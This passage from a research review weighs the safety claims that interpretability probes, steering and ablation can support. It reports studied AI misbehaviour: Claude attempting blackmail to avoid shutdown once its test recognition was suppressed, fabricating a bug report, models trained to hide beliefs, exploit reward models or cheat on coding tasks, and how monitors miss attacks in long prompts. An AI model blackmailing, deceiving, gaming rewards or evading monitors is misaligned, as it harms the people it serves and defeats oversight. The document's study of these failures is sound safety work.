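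The architecture allows a direct edit. Raising kᵢ by 0.5 while holding ε fixed adds 0.5 × Kᵢ · γ(y) to the score of every token y. Because Kᵢ and γ(y) are fixed parameters, the edit changes each token's score by the same amount in every context. That might be enough to make a text mention coffee, but probably not to make its argument more careful. Adding the vector at an earlier layer lets the remaining layers adapt the change to the context, but the effect on the scores can't then be predicted exactly.

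Those layers can respond in surprising ways. In experiments on ordinary language models, *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) describes a single vector trained to steer towards a different task at each of four strengths. It also reports pairs of vectors that steered towards their own tasks when used separately, but towards an unrelated task when added together. Steerling adds concept embeddings together before injecting them, so testing each concept alone may not predict the effect of the combination. Editing several concept values directly would avoid this problem, because their effects on the token scores add up.

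## Which safety claims each kind of evidence supports

A developer might cite a probe that detects nothing, a successful edit, or a concept value in a model such as Steerling-8B to argue that an AI system is safe. Often the result is not enough to support the argument. The developer may want to claim that a dangerous state, such as an intention to deceive, is present or absent, that the model relies on it, that changing it will reliably change behaviour, or that removing it has eliminated the behaviour.

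### Matching the wording to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues use refusal as an example. If activations at one layer predict whether a model will refuse a harmful request, a researcher can claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing those activations makes refusals more common, the researcher can claim that the edit changes refusal under the tested conditions. The result doesn't show that the edited direction is the model's own refusal mechanism, or that the edit will work against a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusals).

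Joshi and colleagues hold that ordinary interventions cannot establish counterfactual claims, such as that the network would have refused one particular request, without a further model of what stays fixed. That seems too strict for a neural network, because an experimenter can rerun the same prompt with the same random numbers and change only one activation. It is harder to decide which change to that activation amounts to, say, "not having recognised the test".

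A language model classified 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to estimate how often papers overstate their evidence. In 53.5% of the usable cases, a reader could take the wording to claim more than the method can establish. Typically, the method was an intervention and the wording implied that the researchers had found the only mechanism behind a behaviour. The share falls to 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" don't count as overstatement. These figures describe the wording, not whether the findings are right, and other language models that repeated the classification agreed only moderately.

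In the amnesic probing experiments, removing part-of-speech information harmed BERT's predictions far more than removing random directions did. The paper incorrectly says that the removal had "minimal effect."

### Detecting lies

Lying is a good test case for claims that a dangerous state is present, because a model's output may differ from the information in its activations. A convincing detector must separate lies from honest answers on unfamiliar data, with few false alarms and without relying only on the circumstances that usually accompany lies.

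Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on contrasting pairs of prompts. They reported that the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated this work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the code that sets the alarm threshold. After they corrected it, the detection rate was 73.2%.

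The choice of threshold matters even when a probe ranks cases very well. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents working under pressure, reports a probe for falsification with an AUROC (also called AUC) of 0.979, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The probe caught 56.8% of cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%. False alarms also add up over a conversation. If they were independent, a 1% risk per turn would give an 18% chance of at least one in 20 turns.

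This probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash while that model processed transcripts that Gemini had produced. It therefore detected signs of falsification in a record of Gemini's actions and had no access to Gemini's own activations.

Detectors often do worse on new kinds of lie. According to Cooney and colleagues, detectors, including probes of the Goldowsky-Dill type, scored near chance in many settings on a 2025 benchmark called Liars' Bench. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) adds that detectors do especially badly when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie, which is where reading activations should help most. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) therefore also tests its probes on types of lie absent from their training data. In one of these types, a user who has stated a harmful aim asks a question, and the model claims not to know the answer.

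A lie detector can do worse than chance. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) calls a detector "inverted" if its AUROC is below 0.5, which means it tends to rank honest answers above lies. The paper sets one threshold by the share of ordinary responses that the detector flags, and another by the share of honest answers it flags in the same setting as the lies. A threshold that rarely flags ordinary responses may still flag many honest answers to sensitive questions.

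### What the probes had learned instead

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the reasons behind such failures. They had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or an astronomer from antiquity, and collected 8,916 true and false responses. They then tested eight earlier probes. Many failed, particularly when the true and the false answer both followed the same instruction to play a character. In the training data for several of these probes, the instructions alone had been enough to tell honest examples from dishonest ones.

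Three further tests reversed correlations that a probe might have learned:

- Examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the false answer becomes the more likely one.
- The model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but has no instruction to say so.
- The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer breaks this rule, "(13)", and the false one follows it, "[11]".

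All eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. In the last test, a probe that measures obedience instead of honesty would rate "[11]" as more honest than "(13)". A new linear probe, trained on simple facts and on answers that break instructions, passed all three. That is encouraging, but its designers knew which confusions to guard against, and it could still fail on a different one.

Whether a probe has failed can also depend on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count any statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's answers in its usual assistant role. The more common definition is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. Under that definition, a model that has fully taken on the astronomer's beliefs may not be lying.

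Cooney and colleagues use the common definition of deception, which requires evidence of what a model believes. They surveyed seven families of models trained to behave deceptively and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. For example, a model trained to call the sky green might have come to believe it, or might repeat it without believing it.

Researchers trained 13 models that state a hidden belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. One model's hidden belief is that its user is a woman. It uses the feminine form "allée" when it translates "I went to the bakery" into French, but when someone asks about the user's gender, it replies that it has no information.

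Across 31 models, all four detectors in the study tended to detect prompted lies better in more capable models. Detectors based on activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies from the original models, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the new models trained to deceive. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so 0.5 is chance. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning reveals their beliefs.

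### Probes as monitors

A monitor triggers a response outside the network, such as blocking a request or sending it to a reviewer. The direction it reads must correlate reliably with the danger but need not affect the output. In the invented network with three numbers, a, b and c, a monitor for French could use b, which has no effect on the output, as long as b stayed correlated with French.

Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This presence claim is easier to check than one about lying, because experts can read a request and decide whether it is harmful. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report error rates on test data that differ from the training data. The table compares a plain linear probe, the probe they selected for further experiments, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify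 the request.

| Type of request | Error | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | False alarms | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless short security questions | False alarms | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Ordinary very long requests | False alarms | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks | Misses | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long requests | Misses | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
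| Attacks spread over several turns | Misses | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

The linear probe missed nearly all attacks in long requests because it averages its score over every token. Suppose 100 tokens of an attack score 5 each and the other 899,900 tokens in the prompt score −1. The average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so the attack still scores 5. Taking a maximum over so many tokens can cause false alarms. One design caught every long attack but flagged 82% of ordinary long requests.

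When attacks are rare, even a probe with a low false-positive rate can raise mostly false alarms. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, a million short requests would contain 100 attacks. The selected probe would catch about 91 of them and raise about 7,000 false alarms. Kramár and colleagues therefore suggest letting the probe decide clear cases and passing uncertain ones to a language model. Passing on about 8% of requests gave a lower error than either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide. Kramár and colleagues also report that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

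Training can also break the correlation a monitor relies on. Suppose developers penalised the three-number network whenever a monitor that reads b detected French. Training could reduce the penalty by changing b without changing the French output, since the output doesn't depend on b. Reducing the penalty this way would be harder if the monitor read a, which the output does depend on, but the network could still learn to produce French without using a. Evidence that a model relies on a representation may therefore make a monitor of that representation more trustworthy when the model is trained against it, even though monitoring doesn't ordinarily require such evidence.

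### Why silence is weak evidence of absence

Suppose a response has a 10% probability of being deceptive, and a probe flags 73.2% of deceptive responses and 1% of honest ones. If the probe doesn't flag the response, the probability falls to 2.9%. But if any lie in the response would be of a new kind that the probe detects no better than chance, the probability stays at 10%. The developer usually doesn't know which case applies.

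Measuring how often a probe misses hidden beliefs requires examples in which the model certainly has one. But Cooney and colleagues point out that proving a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection. Every test set therefore consists of lies that some method could already detect, and may lack the most worrying ones. Their "strong hope" is that lie detectors will one day let us say, for example, that a model is at least 95% likely not to believe it has a certain goal. Cooney and colleagues consider this well out of reach for current methods.

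More expressive tools can also miss concepts that a model states openly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested. In one test, Claude often wrote that the situation looked like a test, but the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned this less often. They sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, and even the descriptions of tokens right next to Claude's remark didn't mention a test.

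The choice of layer can matter just as much. The same study included a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that its developers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models (the models that score answers during training) and to hide this. Descriptions from a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned these biases in connection with the model's behaviour. Descriptions from a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned some of the individual biases but not reward models. An auditor who had used only the later layer could have concluded that the model did not represent the reason for its behaviour.

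A strong claim that a hidden state is absent would need high detection rates on several unrelated kinds of hidden state, a search over layers and tokens, and agreement between methods that fail for different reasons. A single confirmed case that all the methods miss would refute it. The Jacobian lens, which lists the words an activation makes the model likely to say, has already missed a harmless case, in which Claude tracked the length of a line without any numbers appearing in the lens.

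### Whether Claude relies on recognising a test

A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test may behave worse in real use. In its 2026 audits, Anthropic examined whether Claude recognises tests without saying so and whether this affects its behaviour.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined the first question on seven alignment tests and nine capability tests. They took 50 random tokens from each response, had the autoencoder describe the activations, and counted a transcript as showing recognition of the test if a grader found it in any of the 50 descriptions. More than 5% of transcripts showed recognition on 10 of the 16 tests. On seven of those 10, Opus 4.6 never mentioned a test. In a control sample of 50 transcripts from real coding sessions at Anthropic, the method flagged two, both about designing evaluations.

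The 5% line is uncertain. With 2 positives in 50, the true rate in such sessions could plausibly be from below 1% to about 14%. The score also depends on how many tokens are checked. If the grader were wrong about one description in a thousand, about 5% of transcripts would count by mistake. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the score only to compare conditions, since a score of 20% doesn't mean that Claude believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

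Two experiments support the comparison. Steering Opus 4.6 towards or away from recognising a test moved the score in the expected direction on all six tests tried. Rewriting the prompts of eleven tests to look more like real use lowered the score or left it unchanged on every one, though several differences were within the noise.

A simpler score based on the Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, partly agrees. It measures how strongly the words "fictional" and "simulation" appear compared with a hundred unrelated words. At the start of Opus 4.6's turns, the score distinguished positions where the autoencoder's output had indicated recognition from other positions, with an AUROC of 0.853. But 6 of the 16 tests scored no higher on average than ordinary conversations with Claude, so the score can't reliably classify a single transcript.

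All this concerns whether the state is present. To test whether Claude relies on it, Gurnee and colleagues used a scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email. It learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that day. They took 28 tokens related to artificial situations, such as "fake", "scenario" and "benchmark", and removed their lens vectors from the middle layers at every position. They ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each:

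| Condition | Claude says it is in a test | Claude attempts blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 71% | 0 of 180 |
| Vectors removed | 3% | 13 of 180 |

The change in stated recognition is the weaker result, because removing vectors that promote these words should make Claude write them less often. The increase in blackmail is harder to explain that way. Without the intervention, about 52 responses didn't mention a test, and none of them attempted blackmail. If not mentioning the test were enough to produce blackmail at the 7% rate seen with the intervention, about four of them should have attempted it, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in fifty. Sonnet 4.5 may have recognised the test in those responses too, without writing it down.

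The comparison is with no intervention, so it doesn't separate the effect of losing test recognition from the general effect of removing 28 vectors. Comparing with the removal of 28 unrelated vectors would help separate them. The vectors may also have meanings other than "this is a test". When Opus 4.6 invented a software bug and presented it as real, the lens also showed "fake", apparently about the model's own action. Removing "fake" could therefore weaken Claude's recognition of dishonest actions as well as staged situations.

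Another experiment from the same paper has a better control. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on honesty and ethics when someone interrupted a task to ask for them, then tested it on other tasks without asking for reflections. In one test, Claude has to write the progress report for an agent that failed to find a software bug and secretly planted one. Training reduced the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, where 0 is an open admission and 1 presents the fake bug as real.

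Removing the lens vectors of 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22, while the untrained model's stayed at 0.25. The removal undid most of what training had added without making Claude more dishonest in general, which is good evidence that the improvement depended on those vectors. On a second test, about hidden instructions to deceive users, the same kind of removal raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23 and the untrained model's from 0.38 to 0.48, so part of that effect was probably general.

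These results don't measure how often Claude would misbehave in deployment. The 13 attempts came from six invented scenarios designed to tempt Claude, with its activations altered in a way that may never occur naturally. In most of the altered runs, Claude still refused on ethical grounds. The experiment shows that a result of 0 in 180 depended partly on something other than ethics, which is reason enough not to treat such a result as a forecast of real use.

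### Reliable control

The blackmail experiment changed Claude's decision in about 7% of runs. This supports the claim that recognising a test affects how often Claude chooses blackmail. Using an intervention as a safeguard requires much stronger evidence, because a safeguard has to work in nearly every case, including untested ones.

Joshi and colleagues say that how precisely researchers must separate concepts depends on the purpose. A detector can work with any mixture of concepts in which a straight boundary still separates the two classes. Steering may only need the right group of related directions to be separated from the others. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying each element separately. They present these as minimum requirements and ask for experiments to find out how much separation is enough in practice.

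The concept swaps in Claude's J-space and the edit to its rhyme each failed in roughly half of the trials, so even the best demonstrations fall well short of reliable control. Because the best direction for a concept varies between contexts, a vector that reduces deception on average could have no effect in some conversations and increase it in others.

To support a claim of reliable control, developers would have to fix the vector and its strength in advance, test them on new topics and formats, measure side effects on other concepts, and report the worst results as well as the average. Even with a good average, the claim would not hold if the edit failed or backfired in one important type of situation.

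### Showing that a behaviour is gone

If a behaviour doesn't occur in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. For 0 of 180 trials, that limit is 1.7%, which could still mean thousands of cases in a million uses. The limit applies only to the conditions tested. In the blackmail scenario, the rate was 7% after the researchers changed what Claude recognised.

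Removing a concept from activations adds further uncertainty, because nonlinear traces of the concept may remain and later components may compensate for its removal. The removed vectors may also account for only part of the behaviour. In the second test of Haiku's honesty, the trained model remained more honest than the untrained one after the removal, so some of the trained behaviour must have depended on something other than those vectors.

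Gurnee and colleagues also studied successive versions of a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Its developers first trained it on documents describing ways to cheat, then rewarded it on coding tasks, and finally gave it safety training. The lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" at the start of the model's answers to ordinary coding requests. These words hardly appeared in a version without this history. They were already common after the model was trained on the documents, before it was rewarded on coding tasks, so they may partly reflect the content of those documents rather than an intention to cheat.

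Safety training made the words less frequent, and the model behaved well in tests that resembled ordinary chats, but it still misbehaved as a coding agent. A developer who relied on the chat tests and the drop in word frequency could have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved. A claim that training eliminated a behaviour needs tests in the settings where that behaviour matters most, and a single later occurrence refutes it.

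### Is usefulness enough?

Some researchers prefer to judge interpretability by what it helps people do. Joshi and colleagues attribute this "pragmatic" view to Nanda and colleagues (2025), who recommend choosing practical tasks on which success would mean real progress towards a larger goal. On this view, a method that helps auditors find a hidden objective is valuable whether or not its features match the network's true variables. This avoids relying on scores such as reconstruction error, which can be excellent while revealing little about what the network has learned.

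The audit of the altered Haiku 3.5 was a test of this kind. The auditor, another Claude model, had to discover that Haiku knew it was exploiting errors in reward models. The auditor could succeed without seeing the training data when it had a natural language autoencoder and could talk to Haiku. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. When the auditor could search the pretraining documents, searching alone worked well and the natural language autoencoder added nothing. The natural language autoencoder also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the auditor found.

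The strongest practical result may come from a real fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the team to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. The descriptions often contain false details, but that mattered little here because the team could check the hypothesis against the training data.

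Joshi and colleagues object that success on a practical task is informative only if it depends on something that also holds outside the task. For example, probes built on sparse autoencoders have failed when the data changed. Joshi and colleagues argue that to predict when a method will stop working, researchers should say which quantity they are estimating and which other explanations would fit the same results.

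In an evaluation of the Jacobian lens, an auditing agent with the lens did about as well as one with the natural language autoencoder on four of six cases. But the answers used for grading came from the earlier autoencoder study, so if the autoencoder was wrong about what Claude was thinking, an agent could score well by repeating the mistake. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

An explicit causal theory still needs practical tests, because its guarantees depend on assumptions that nobody can fully check in a large model. The Gemini team tested a linear probe on long prompts and found that it misses attacks in them. Von Klinski and colleagues combine causal theory with practical tests. They name a rival explanation, such as obedience, and then build data that separates obedience from truth.

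Usefulness on varied data is the right standard for monitoring and for generating hypotheses, because people can measure the errors or check the hypothesis independently. Cooney and colleagues make a similar point with their "weak hope" that a lie detector, as one auditing tool among many, may help even if it detects general misbehaviour instead of lying. But claims that a state is absent or that a behaviour is gone cover cases that nobody can inspect, so they need an argument for why those cases should be similar to the tested ones, however good the test results are.

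| Claim | What would support it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous state is present | Accurate detection on new data, with few false alarms and with rival explanations ruled out | The detector follows something else, such as obedience |
| It is absent | High detection rates on many kinds of hidden state, and agreement between independent methods | A confirmed case that the methods miss |
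| The model relies on it | Removing or swapping natural values changes behaviour more than matched controls do | An unrelated edit has the same effect, or the edit removed something else |
| Changing it will reliably change behaviour | A fixed edit works across new contexts, including the worst cases, with few side effects | An important context in which it fails or backfires |
| Removing it has eliminated the behaviour | No recurrence in demanding tests of the settings that matter, with checks for compensation | One recurrence |
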